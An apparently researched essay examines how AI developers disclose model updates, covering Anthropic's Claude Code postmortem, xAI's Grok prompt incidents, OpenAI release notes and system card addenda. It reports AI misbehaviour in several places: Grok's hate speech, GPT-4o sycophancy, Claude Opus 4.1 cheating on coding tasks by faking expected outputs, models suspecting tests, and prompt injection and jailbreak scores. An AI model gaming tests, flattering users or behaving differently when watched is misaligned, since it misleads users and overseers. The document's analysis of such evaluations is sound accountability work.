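Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem, this time about Claude Code. The faults were in the software around the model, whose weights had not changed. Each fault got through testing in a different way.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it set Claude Code's default reasoning effort to high, and some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its internal tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks, so Anthropic knew about the loss when it made the change. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the default, and on April 7 Anthropic changed it back to high.

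The March 26 change was meant to save time and money. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can refer back to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper, but clears them from the cache after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after an hour therefore has to pay for the whole conversation to be processed again. Anthropic wanted to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done anything, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also made requests miss the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some people reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

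This change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10. It later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code, with enough surrounding code for context. The reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

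When Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 on April 16, it also added a sentence to Claude Code's system prompt because the new model was wordy. The sentence limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and to 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines of the prompt to measure each one's effect, on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed "a 3% drop" for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits on April 20.

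The postmortem appeared on April 23, three days after the last fix, which is prompt by Google's standard, but users had been complaining since early March. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, calling the month's wait "crummy". Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits but did not estimate how many users or sessions any of the three changes had affected.

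### What users measured

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, had by then published a much more detailed audit than any other user. It covered 6,852 Claude Code session files, 17,871 blocks of thinking and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing first. The average number of times it read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to figures Claw Times takes from The Register. An automatic check for behaviour such as stopping early or asking for needless permission had never gone off before March 8, but then did so about ten times a day until the end of the month.

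Laurenzo also estimated that Claude's thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that the audit had probably misread some of the data. Claude Code had begun to hide the model's thinking from users, so the transcripts saved on their computers no longer contained it. Cherny also said that on February 9 Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model determines how long it thinks.

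Hidden thinking could explain the 67% figure, but it can't explain the drop in code reading, because that measure comes from tool calls. The audit covers only one team's work, and the team's tasks may have changed over those weeks. Still, Anthropic's postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so readers cannot tell whether the company ruled it out as a further cause. The symptoms in the audit closely match the three official causes, according to InfoQ, but the dates match less well.

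Other outside figures are less informative. Kennedy's team reported a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks, but Nolan's article does not explain how the team combined these measures. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This compares two models and shows almost no difference between them.

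One Reddit user claimed that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic announced their removal. The phrases InfoQ quotes from this user, such as "short and concise", differ from the sentence Anthropic said it had removed, so both accounts could be true.

### What counts as disclosure

In mid-April, before the postmortem, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Anthropic had "quietly" reduced the default effort. Anthropic objected that it had listed the change in its changelog and shown users a pop-up. Cherny added that Claude Code had displayed the effort level the first few times people opened it after the change.

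NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces the changelog entry, in which Anthropic tells users that Opus 4.6 now defaults to medium effort for Max and Team subscribers and explains how to change the setting. The change was not a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense, because a public document tied it to a version and a date.

The notice still did not help some of the users it was meant for. One programmer told Cherny that they learned of the new default only when output quality "nosedived", and that they lost about a day of work as a result. According to Nolan, Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app could not change the setting. The entry also names only Opus 4.6, while the postmortem lists Sonnet 4.6 as affected too.

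Anthropic's description of medium effort is a more serious problem. The company adequately disclosed the change, but told users that medium effort was "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and worked well for most tasks. It left out the finding of slightly lower intelligence, which users would need to decide whether to switch back.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had really made the changes because it was short of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies ever degrading its models on purpose. Less thinking and shorter histories save both computing power and users' time, so the changes fit either explanation.

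### How much is a 3% drop?

Anthropic did not name the evaluation that showed the drop or report how many tasks it contained. It also did not make clear whether the 3% drop was in percentage points or relative to the old score. If Claude had been passing 70% of the tasks, the first would take it to 67% and the second to 67.9%.

The number of tasks matters because scores vary by chance. Suppose two versions each attempt *n* separate tasks, one passing 70% and the other 67%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between them would typically vary by luck, is

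√(0.70 × 0.30 / *n* + 0.67 × 0.33 / *n*)

| Tasks per version | Standard error | Size of a 3-point drop | Chance that two equally good versions differ by at least 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.9 points | 1.0 standard errors | About 30% |
| 5,000 | 0.9 points | 3.2 standard errors | About 0.1% |

The drop could easily be noise with 500 tasks but almost certainly is not with 5,000. A developer can distinguish a real drop from noise with fewer tasks by testing both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task, but Anthropic did not describe its method.

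Only one of several evaluations showed the drop, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. If ten independent evaluations of 500 tasks each were run on a prompt that had no effect, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one showed a drop of three points or more for a particular model, and about a 20% chance that the same evaluation showed such a drop for both models. The matching result for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is therefore better evidence than a drop in one model would have been, but it is not conclusive without the sample sizes. Removing the sentence was sensible either way, since the only downside was longer answers.

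### xAI's explanations of Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI runs an account on X through which Grok replies to people's posts. In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change instructed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic and broke company policy.

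xAI dated the cause precisely, but it did not publish the added text, name the person responsible or estimate how many replies were affected. It admitted that this person had got round its review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Around the same time as the May incident, Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible.

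xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It also promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, which accidentally restored old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt.

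The July account explains the cause much better. Like Anthropic, xAI ran ablations, and it published the three instructions it held responsible, which Willison (2025) reproduces. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that together these instructions made Grok put engagement ahead of its values and reinforce hate speech already in a thread. It published no results from the ablations and did not explain whether it had tested the update or, if it had, how the update had passed.

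xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. On July 12, however, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted by Maginative). Both explanations could be partly right, because a model's training affects how it responds to a bad instruction. If Musk was right, though, deleting three sentences removed the trigger but not the root cause.

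### The cases compared

| | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, April 2026 | xAI, May 2025 | xAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Start and end dates for each bug | Start and end dates for each change | Time of the prompt change | Time of the update; 16 hours live |
| Impact | Percentages for one bug of three | Affected models and products, no counts | No figures | No figures |
| Root cause | Detailed, with code | Detailed, with the prompt's wording | Unauthorised edit, wording withheld | Old instructions, with their wording |
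| Why checks failed | Insensitive evaluations, privacy limits, no link from complaints to changes | Narrow evaluations, staff on different builds, a rare condition | Someone got round the review | No explanation |
| Corrective actions | Better evaluations and tools, no targets | Evaluations for every prompt change, gradual rollouts | Public prompts, stricter review, constant monitoring | Old code removed, new prompt published |

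Later incidents give some idea of how well the earlier promises worked. xAI promised constant monitoring in May, but the July update stayed live for 16 hours. Publishing prompts is also of limited use if other code can add instructions to them, as happened in July.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in September 2025, but when users complained in March 2026, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problem. However, the 2025 promises covered the servers that run Claude, not Claude Code, where the new faults were. In 2026 the company could immediately confirm that the servers were working properly. Google advises companies whose failures resemble earlier ones to ask whether they chose the right actions the first time.

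Outsiders can check only some of the promises Anthropic made in April 2026. Anthropic said it would explain product decisions on a new X account, @ClaudeDevs, and anyone can see whether it does. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, but it did not promise to publish the results. On November 4, 2026, Anthropic announced in the Claude Code changelog that it had removed a fix that preserved the model's earlier thinking when users resumed certain older conversations. It wrote that this thinking "can now be dropped". Lost thinking had also made Claude forgetful in March, but the entry mentions no test of how the removal affects quality.

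## What release notes say about model updates

Most updates never get a postmortem, and a release note is often the only public account of them. OpenAI's model release notes go back to July 2024, so they cover updates from before and after May 2, 2025, when the company promised to announce changes to ChatGPT's models proactively and explain known limitations with every incremental update.

### Entries from before the promise

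On August 12, 2024, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o with the stock phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements". Its experiments and user feedback had suggested that people tended to prefer the new version, but OpenAI could not describe exactly how the answers differed. It called measuring and communicating such changes "an ongoing area of research". They are hard to describe because retraining a chat model makes small changes to its answers to almost every question, and no standard test shows whether the result is friendlier, vaguer or more long-winded. But without any new research, OpenAI could have published how many users in its experiments had preferred the update.

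The entry for November 5, 2024 has even less detail. OpenAI listed the plans on which it had updated GPT-4o mini but did not describe the update.

OpenAI was more specific on January 29, 2025. It moved the end of GPT-4o's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and named five benchmarks on which the model had improved: MMMU and MathVista for images, GPQA and MATH for science and mathematics, and MMLU for general knowledge. It gave no scores, so readers cannot tell how large the gains were. They also cannot tell whether the model got worse on tests that OpenAI did not name. The last change listed, more frequent use of emoji, was the easiest for ordinary users to check.

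The next update, on March 27, 2025, was probably GG, the version that OpenAI restored a month later. According to The New York Times, GG was also sycophantic. Under the heading "Fuzzy" improvements, OpenAI reported early testers' impression that the model better understood the intent behind their prompts, but OpenAI did not mention flattery in the release note.

In its April 25 entry for the faulty update, OpenAI described GPT-4o as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". It also mentioned better timing in saving memories and better problem-solving in science and mathematics. Nothing in the entry would have warned a reader of the fault, and it reads much like entries for updates that caused no scandal, such as the one from January 2026 in which OpenAI promised exchanges that feel "smoother and more natural".

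### Counting the entries since May 2025

The table covers every entry in the model release notes from May 2, 2025 to November 24, 2026 about a change to an existing model. It leaves out model launches, model retirements and Model Spec revisions. The last row comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of the log.

| Date | Change | Finding mentioned | Known limitations |
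|---|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2025 | GPT-4o calls the image tool more reliably | None | None |
| June 6, 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an o4-mini snapshot | More content flags | None |
| June 7, 2025 | More natural voice, better translation | Occasional loss of audio quality | Two |
| October 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Instant handles distress better | "Just as well as GPT-5 Thinking" | None |
| January 22, 2026 | More conversational GPT-5.2 Instant | None | None |
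| February 4, 2026 | Changes to GPT-5.2's thinking time | Users prefer faster answers | None |
| February 10, 2026 | More measured tone in GPT-5.2 Instant | None | None |
| March 3, 2026 | More accurate answers and fewer caveats from GPT-5.3 Instant | None | None |
| March 16, 2026 | Fewer teaser phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant | None | None |
| May 28, 2026 | More readable answers from GPT-5.5 Instant | None | None |
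| October 29, 2026 | Shorter, less flattering answers from GPT-6 | None | None |

OpenAI listed known limitations in one of the eleven entries and mentioned some finding in words in four. It gave no test scores in any of them. The March 3 entry is a borderline case because OpenAI called it an update, although it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant. Without that entry, one in ten lists known limitations.

OpenAI included a short but useful warning in its release notes for the June 2025 voice update. It wrote that the new version might slightly reduce audio quality, with unexpected changes in tone and pitch that were more noticeable in some voices. It also warned that the voice still occasionally produced sounds resembling advertisements, gibberish or background music. OpenAI did not estimate how often either fault occurred, but users who heard these sounds could learn from the notes that the fault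 was known.

OpenAI's separate log for ChatGPT has another good example from the same month. On June 13, 2025, OpenAI announced that users in its tests had preferred an upgraded version of ChatGPT's search. It warned that answers might be longer, that the model's reasoning sometimes appeared unexpectedly on simple questions, and that ChatGPT could still make mistakes. Both examples appeared within six weeks of the promise. Neither log has a comparable list for any later update to an existing chat, search or voice model.

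OpenAI promised to explain only *known* limitations, so when an entry lists none, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI found none or left them out. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, and an update to reduce teaser phrases followed on March 16. OpenAI may have learned of these phrases only from users, but if its testers had already noticed them, it should have mentioned them in the March 3 entry.

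### Style updates and missing scores

Most of the 2026 entries concern style, which is hard to score. OpenAI wrote on March 3 that problems of tone, relevance and flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". But it also promised more accurate answers in that entry, and developers routinely score accuracy.

OpenAI also often describes what users should experience instead of reporting measurements. It wrote that "users should notice" more measured responses after the February 10 update. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reports that programmers could reach the updated model through the alias `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` and that Altman described the update as "Not a huge change, but hopefully you find it a little better." OpenAI's own entry gives no estimate, even a rough one, of the size of the change.

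Flattery is a better test of the promise, because OpenAI had published scores from a sycophancy evaluation by August 2025. On August 15, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too reserved, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question". OpenAI distinguished this warmth from sycophancy and reported no increase in sycophancy on the internal evaluations it had used for GPT-5's system card. This is the most relevant evidence in any of OpenAI's style entries, since it addresses the change's most obvious risk. But OpenAI left out the new score, so readers could not compare it with the 0.052 published for the main GPT-5 model.

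In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to "reduce overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. This implies that the model had been too flattering for some users. OpenAI specified who would get the update: people on the Free and Go plans, people who were not signed in, and Plus and Pro subscribers only after they had reached their GPT-6 message limits. It did not explain how flattering the model had been, how much the update helped, or how the problem had got through the evaluations it added after April 2025.

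### Changes announced late or not at all

The one-sentence entry about the o4-mini rollback of June 2025 is the only one in either log that mentions the faulty snapshot. OpenAI had deployed the snapshot without a release note, about a month after promising to announce updates proactively. If the company's monitoring had not detected an increase in content flags, the logs would not mention the change at all. The entry is evidence that the monitoring worked, but readers cannot tell from it how serious the problem was, because OpenAI did not explain what counts as a content flag, how much the number rose or what kind of content was involved.

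OpenAI reduced thinking time for the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking 25 days before it disclosed the change in its release notes on February 4, 2026. It shortened Standard again on February 3, "based on testing". It announced these cuts only when it restored the Extended setting, which it had lowered by mistake.

The entry also gives no thinking times, before or after. OpenAI called the second cut to Standard "small" but did not describe the size of the first. Standard matters most because it is the default, so many people would have had the shorter setting without choosing it. OpenAI had made it the default for GPT-5 in September 2025, replacing Extended for Plus subscribers, and said in the ChatGPT log that it was responding to complaints about slow answers. Most users may well want faster replies, but those who care more about quality need to know when the balance between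 the two changes.

In June 2026 OpenAI also renamed two of these settings, from Standard to Medium and from Extended to High, and removed Light. Anyone comparing results from before and after the change needs the conversion table in the ChatGPT log.

### Several logs, with different gaps

Nobody can follow OpenAI's updates by reading a single log. The table compares where some of them appear.

| Event | Model release notes | ChatGPT release notes |
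|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the o4-mini snapshot, June 2025 | Yes | No |
| Warmer GPT-5, August 2025 | No | Yes |
| Launches of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, late 2025 | No | Yes |
| Launch of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | No | No |
| Launch of GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | No | Yes |
| Update to GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | No | Yes |
| Update to GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | No | Yes |
| Less flattering GPT-6, October 29, 2026 | Yes | Not by October 30 |

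Both logs omit the launch of GPT-5.5, a major event that MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026) reported at the time. Paying ChatGPT subscribers received the model, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* described safety evaluations, internal and external red teaming, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Someone who relied on the two logs would first learn of the GPT-5.5 family on May 5, when GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model.

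Four updates to chat models appear only in the ChatGPT notes: the warmer GPT-5, the June and August 2026 updates, and the faster version of GPT-6 Pro released in October 2026. Together with the other eleven, that makes fifteen updates, with only one list of known limitations among them.

The ChatGPT notes contain one clear test figure for an update of this kind. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI replaced the speech-to-text model behind dictation and reported that the new model's word error rate was at least 10% lower than the previous model's for the top languages it tested. The reduction is relative, so if the old model got 50 words wrong in every 1,000, the new one would get 45 or fewer wrong. The notes do not give the error rates themselves.

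OpenAI sometimes publishes results outside its release notes. In its August 6, 2026 entry on GPT-5.6 Sol, it promises "more reliable facts" without giving a number. A separate OpenAI post, *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, reports that on financial, medical and legal prompts that required factual detail, answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with the new Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model. Counting only the scores in release notes therefore somewhat understates how much OpenAI discloses.

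These percentages are hard to interpret without GPT-5.5 Instant's error rate. If half of its answers to these prompts contained an error, the new Sol's rate would be 16%. If only 5% did, it would be 1.6%. The post also compares the new Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant rather than with the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had been available to paying subscribers since July, so its figures don't isolate the effect of the August update.

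Programmers also have to watch the API changelog, where OpenAI warns in one entry that it will regularly update the model behind a name. OpenAI combines news about ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in another list, published in Estonian as *Versioonimärkmed* (2026). The October 2026 launch of GPT-6.1 Terra appears there as a single item covering ChatGPT, Codex and the API. A combined list could solve much of the problem if it included every update and linked to the test results.

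Keeping several logs also leads to contradictions. In May 2026, OpenAI gave June 27 as GPT-4.5's retirement date in one log and June 26 in another.

The date on an entry is not always the date its full text became available. The April 29, 2025 entry about the GPT-4o rollback links to OpenAI's longer explanation, which came out on May 2, so OpenAI must have edited the entry later, but it did not mark the edit. Releasebot, which records when it first detects each entry, picked up the GPT-6 update on its official date, October 29, 2026, but did not detect a Model Spec entry with the same date until November 6. OpenAI may have added that entry late, or Releasebot may have missed it at first.

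### What other developers publish

DeepSeek has sometimes given the figures that OpenAI leaves out. When it moved `deepseek-chat` to a new version on June 28, 2024, its change log included scores for the old and new models. The score rose from 79.88% to 84.76% on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 55.02% to 71.02% on MATH, a mathematics test. DeepSeek listed only improvements, though, so the entry would not have helped customers if the new model did worse on their task.

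Google's changelog for the Gemini API mainly lists which model names are new, which now lead to a different model and which will stop working. OpenAI's consumer notes often lack this practical information. In 2025, for example, Google redirected `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` to newer versions of the model. A programmer who had not read the notice would reasonably have assumed that the name still returned the March model.

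Anthropic's developer notes also focus on names, features and dates. Anthropic is unusual in publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps, which it has done since August 2024. It keeps dated copies of older versions, so readers can compare their wording. When OpenAI announced a new system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026, its release note did not include the text. Anthropic's system prompt page does not cover Claude Code, so it would not have shown the word limits that made Claude Code perform worse in April 2026.

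xAI publishes Grok's prompts on GitHub, which automatically records the lines added and removed in each edit. In July 2025, outsiders could see xAI delete an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The exact wording is better evidence than a developer's summary of it, but it is not a test result. A short instruction can have large effects that nobody would guess from reading it, as the Claude Code and Grok incidents showed.

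### Proposals for more informative notes

Customers mostly want to know whether an update makes a model worse at their own task. In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) tried to answer that question by comparing an old and a new model on the same data and looking for "slices", coherent groups of inputs on which performance has changed. Working out what the inputs in a slice have in common is the hard part, because test data rarely come with the right labels. Once a person can describe the slice and has checked that the change is real, the change is listed as an improvement or a regression.

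They applied the method to six updates of commercial AI services, including GPT-3 and Google Cloud Vision, and found more than 100 slices on which performance had changed significantly. In 63 cases, an update improved the model overall but made it worse on a particular slice.

A model's overall test score can rise even when the model gets worse at one subject. Suppose a test has 900 general questions and 100 about tax, and the old model answers 80% of each group correctly. The new model answers 84% of the general questions correctly but only 60% of the tax questions, so its total rises from 800 correct answers to 816. A release note that reported only the rise from 80% to 81.6% would be accurate but would mislead a company that makes tax software.

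The method is easiest to apply when answers are clearly right or wrong. To use it on changes of tone, a developer would first have to decide how to score tone. It can also find regressions only in the data it examines, so a list based on general test questions might miss a problem that appears in long conversations. Even so, outside researchers produced useful lists without access to the models' internals, which weakens the case for treating behaviour changes as too difficult to describe.

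*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, focuses on the cause of a change rather than its effects. A Reward Report is a document that a developer updates for as long as a system is in use. In it, the developer explains what the system is being trained to maximise, why they chose that goal, which side effects they expect and how they will watch for them. When they change the goal or learn something from deployment, they add the change and the reason for it. The paper works through an example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta.

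OpenAI told the public only in its postmortem that it had added a reward to GPT-4o based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A Reward Report for GPT-4o would have required an entry on the new reward in April 2025, stating what might go wrong if the model learned to please the people clicking and how OpenAI would measure it. Writing that entry might have led someone to notice before launch that OpenAI's deployment process had no sycophancy test.

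Developers have reason to resist this proposal because their reward signals are among their most valuable trade secrets. A public version of the report could describe a signal in general terms, as OpenAI did in its postmortem, without giving its weight. The report would also depend on the developer's honesty and foresight, but a customer with access to both versions of a model can check a ChangeList independently.

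## System card addenda and the updates that get none

An addendum to a model's system card sometimes includes test results that the release notes leave out. It covers only what the developer has changed or tested since the card came out, so readers still need the original card.

Developers sometimes write an addendum for a new version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4.1, which replaced Claude Opus 4 that August. In its addendum for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported new safety scores and stated that the model's safeguards were "largely the same" as those it had described for GPT-5.

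A new product can also prompt an addendum. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (September 15, 2025) covers GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for programming. People could run it in their terminal, in the cloud or from the ChatGPT phone app.

Sometimes the developer adds information about safeguards. OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 system card on April 23, 2026 and updated it the next day to describe safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the API. Its one-sentence note about the update gives the date and subject of the change but does not identify the new passages. The note appears in the records of ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages. OpenAI also announces safeguards in blog posts such as *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which is about noticing risks that emerge over time.

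A developer may publish new test results for a model that people already use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, dated October 27, 2025, contains scores for an update that had reached ChatGPT 24 days earlier.

### What Anthropic retested for Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic's safety policy did not require new tests of Opus 4.1 for dangerous capabilities, because the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, but the company ran automated tests anyway. It also reran tests of harmful requests, child safety, bias, computer use, coding misuse and alignment, some in a shortened form. For example, it ran the tests of single harmful requests only in English.

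Anthropic skipped dangerous-capability tests that need human participants, such as expert red teaming and trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks. It did not ask its government partners to test the new version before release, relying instead on their assessments of Opus 4. It also left out one of its two suites of AI research tests and a survey about how staff use the model.

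| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to prohibited requests | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Cheating on coding tasks that invite it | 9% | 12% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Security challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Score on a virus design task | 0.72 | 0.67 |

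The clearest improvement is in the top row, where harmful responses fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. This drop is well outside the margins of error. The difference in refusals is too small to be meaningful.

Cheating here means meeting the literal requirements of a task without doing the task, for example by writing code that prints the expected answer. Anthropic concluded from slight regressions on some tests for this that Opus 4.1 might cheat somewhat more often in real use, the kind of admission few release notes contain.

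To assess alignment, Anthropic had an AI auditor hold 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, most of them about extreme scenarios. Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It also seemed slightly more likely to suspect it was being tested, which concerned Anthropic because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

The auditing tool had changed since May, but the comparison is fair because Anthropic ran the updated version on both models. On child safety, political bias, malicious coding and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an agent), Anthropic reports only that the two models performed similarly. A company that wants Opus 4.1 to operate a web browser cannot learn from the addendum how often a malicious page would hijack it.

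### GPT-5 before and after October 3

In the October 2025 addendum, OpenAI compares the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, with the October 3 version, which it had trained to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI created two tests for this comparison. On the first, which uses conversations where the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. On the second, which covers unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%.

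The two older figures had not been public before. The tests did not exist when OpenAI launched the August version, and the company ran them on it later. That version failed nearly three-quarters of the cases in a mental health test. It was ChatGPT's default model for seven weeks, and users learned of the result only after OpenAI had replaced it.

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a low score for the old version was almost guaranteed. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary conversations. The gains suggest that OpenAI largely fixed the kinds of failure it targeted, but they do not show how often those failures had occurred. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI put the overall reduction in unsatisfactory responses at 65–80%. The addendum repeats this figure without connecting it to the test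 scores, which imply reductions of 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance.

Some of the other tests also appear in the original GPT-5 card, which OpenAI published on August 7. Together, the two documents give scores for three versions of the model:

| Test | August 7 | August 15 | October 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists jailbreaks: non-violent crime | 0.934 | 0.926 | 0.957 |
| Resists jailbreaks: violence | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.968 |
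| Resists jailbreaks: abuse, disinformation, hate | 0.978 | 0.967 | 0.981 |
| Resists jailbreaks: sexual content | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.969 |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SimpleQA, false answers (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. All four jailbreak scores were slightly lower for the version of August 15, the day OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer. The differences are small enough to be noise, or OpenAI may have changed the tests. But OpenAI's release note for the warmer version mentioned only sycophancy, so readers would not have learned from it about a decline in anything else.

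SimpleQA is a set of about four thousand factual questions. The share of false answers rose by three points, or about 120 questions, between August 15 and October 3. The standard error for a difference between two runs of this size is about 1.1 points, so the increase is probably real, although OpenAI's rounding leaves some doubt. OpenAI does not comment on the increase. ChatGPT can search the web, which should reduce the effect on users, but the update that improved answers to people in distress may also have made the model a little less factual.

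In the August card, OpenAI promised to improve two weak areas in particular, exploitative sexual content and threatening hate speech. The October addendum shows that between August 15 and October 3, the score for sexual content rose from 0.785 to 0.910, while the score for hate speech rose only from 0.780 to 0.791. OpenAI had also promised to fix the model's handling of conflicting instructions, but the addendum includes no test of this. It also omits scores for GPT-5 Thinking, so readers cannot check the claim in OpenAI's October 3 release note that GPT-5 Instant now handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did.

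The two new tests outlasted the update. OpenAI added them to its standard set, and the addendum for GPT-5.1 includes them.

### Models that inherit a card

Some new models have no safety results of their own. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it reported that expert reviewers preferred the model to o3 in every category and that it did better on tests of mathematics, science and programming. For safety, OpenAI referred readers to o3's system card because o3-pro uses the same underlying model and thinks for longer. It likewise relied on the ordinary GPT-5 Thinking model's safety results for the "pro" setting, calling them "strong proxies".

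This argument is stronger for some tests than for others. A model with identical weights will probably refuse similar requests. But developers add computing time to make a model better at hard problems, some of which are dangerous. Suppose a model solves a laboratory problem in 30% of attempts. Eight independent attempts would include at least one correct solution 94% of the time, and a system that could recognise it would be far more capable than its inherited card suggested.

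OpenAI was more selective in *GPT-5.6* (2026), its card for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. It kept the safeguards from the July versions and explained which tests it had not run on the new ones:

- It skipped the tests for AI self-improvement because the new Sol had performed much like the July version on several intelligence tests.
- It skipped one of three tests for the most severe biological risks. The other two were already below their thresholds, so the last could not have changed the decision, which depended on a majority.
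- It tested hacking ability on near-final versions and stated that it had added no new training meant to improve that ability afterwards.

The biology decision is sound under OpenAI's own rule. Readers have to take the self-improvement decision more on trust, because similar scores on general tests do not guarantee similar scores on a specialised one. OpenAI gave its reasons, so readers can at least evaluate them.

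### The Instant updates of 2026

Between January and June 2026, OpenAI updated its Instant models five times without giving them new version numbers.

| Date | Model | Announced change | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational personality | None in the release note |
| February 10 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone | None in the release note |
| March 16 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teaser phrases | None in the release note |
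| May 28 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More readable answers | In another model's card, August 6 |
| June 24 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better grasp of users' intent | In another model's card, August 6 |

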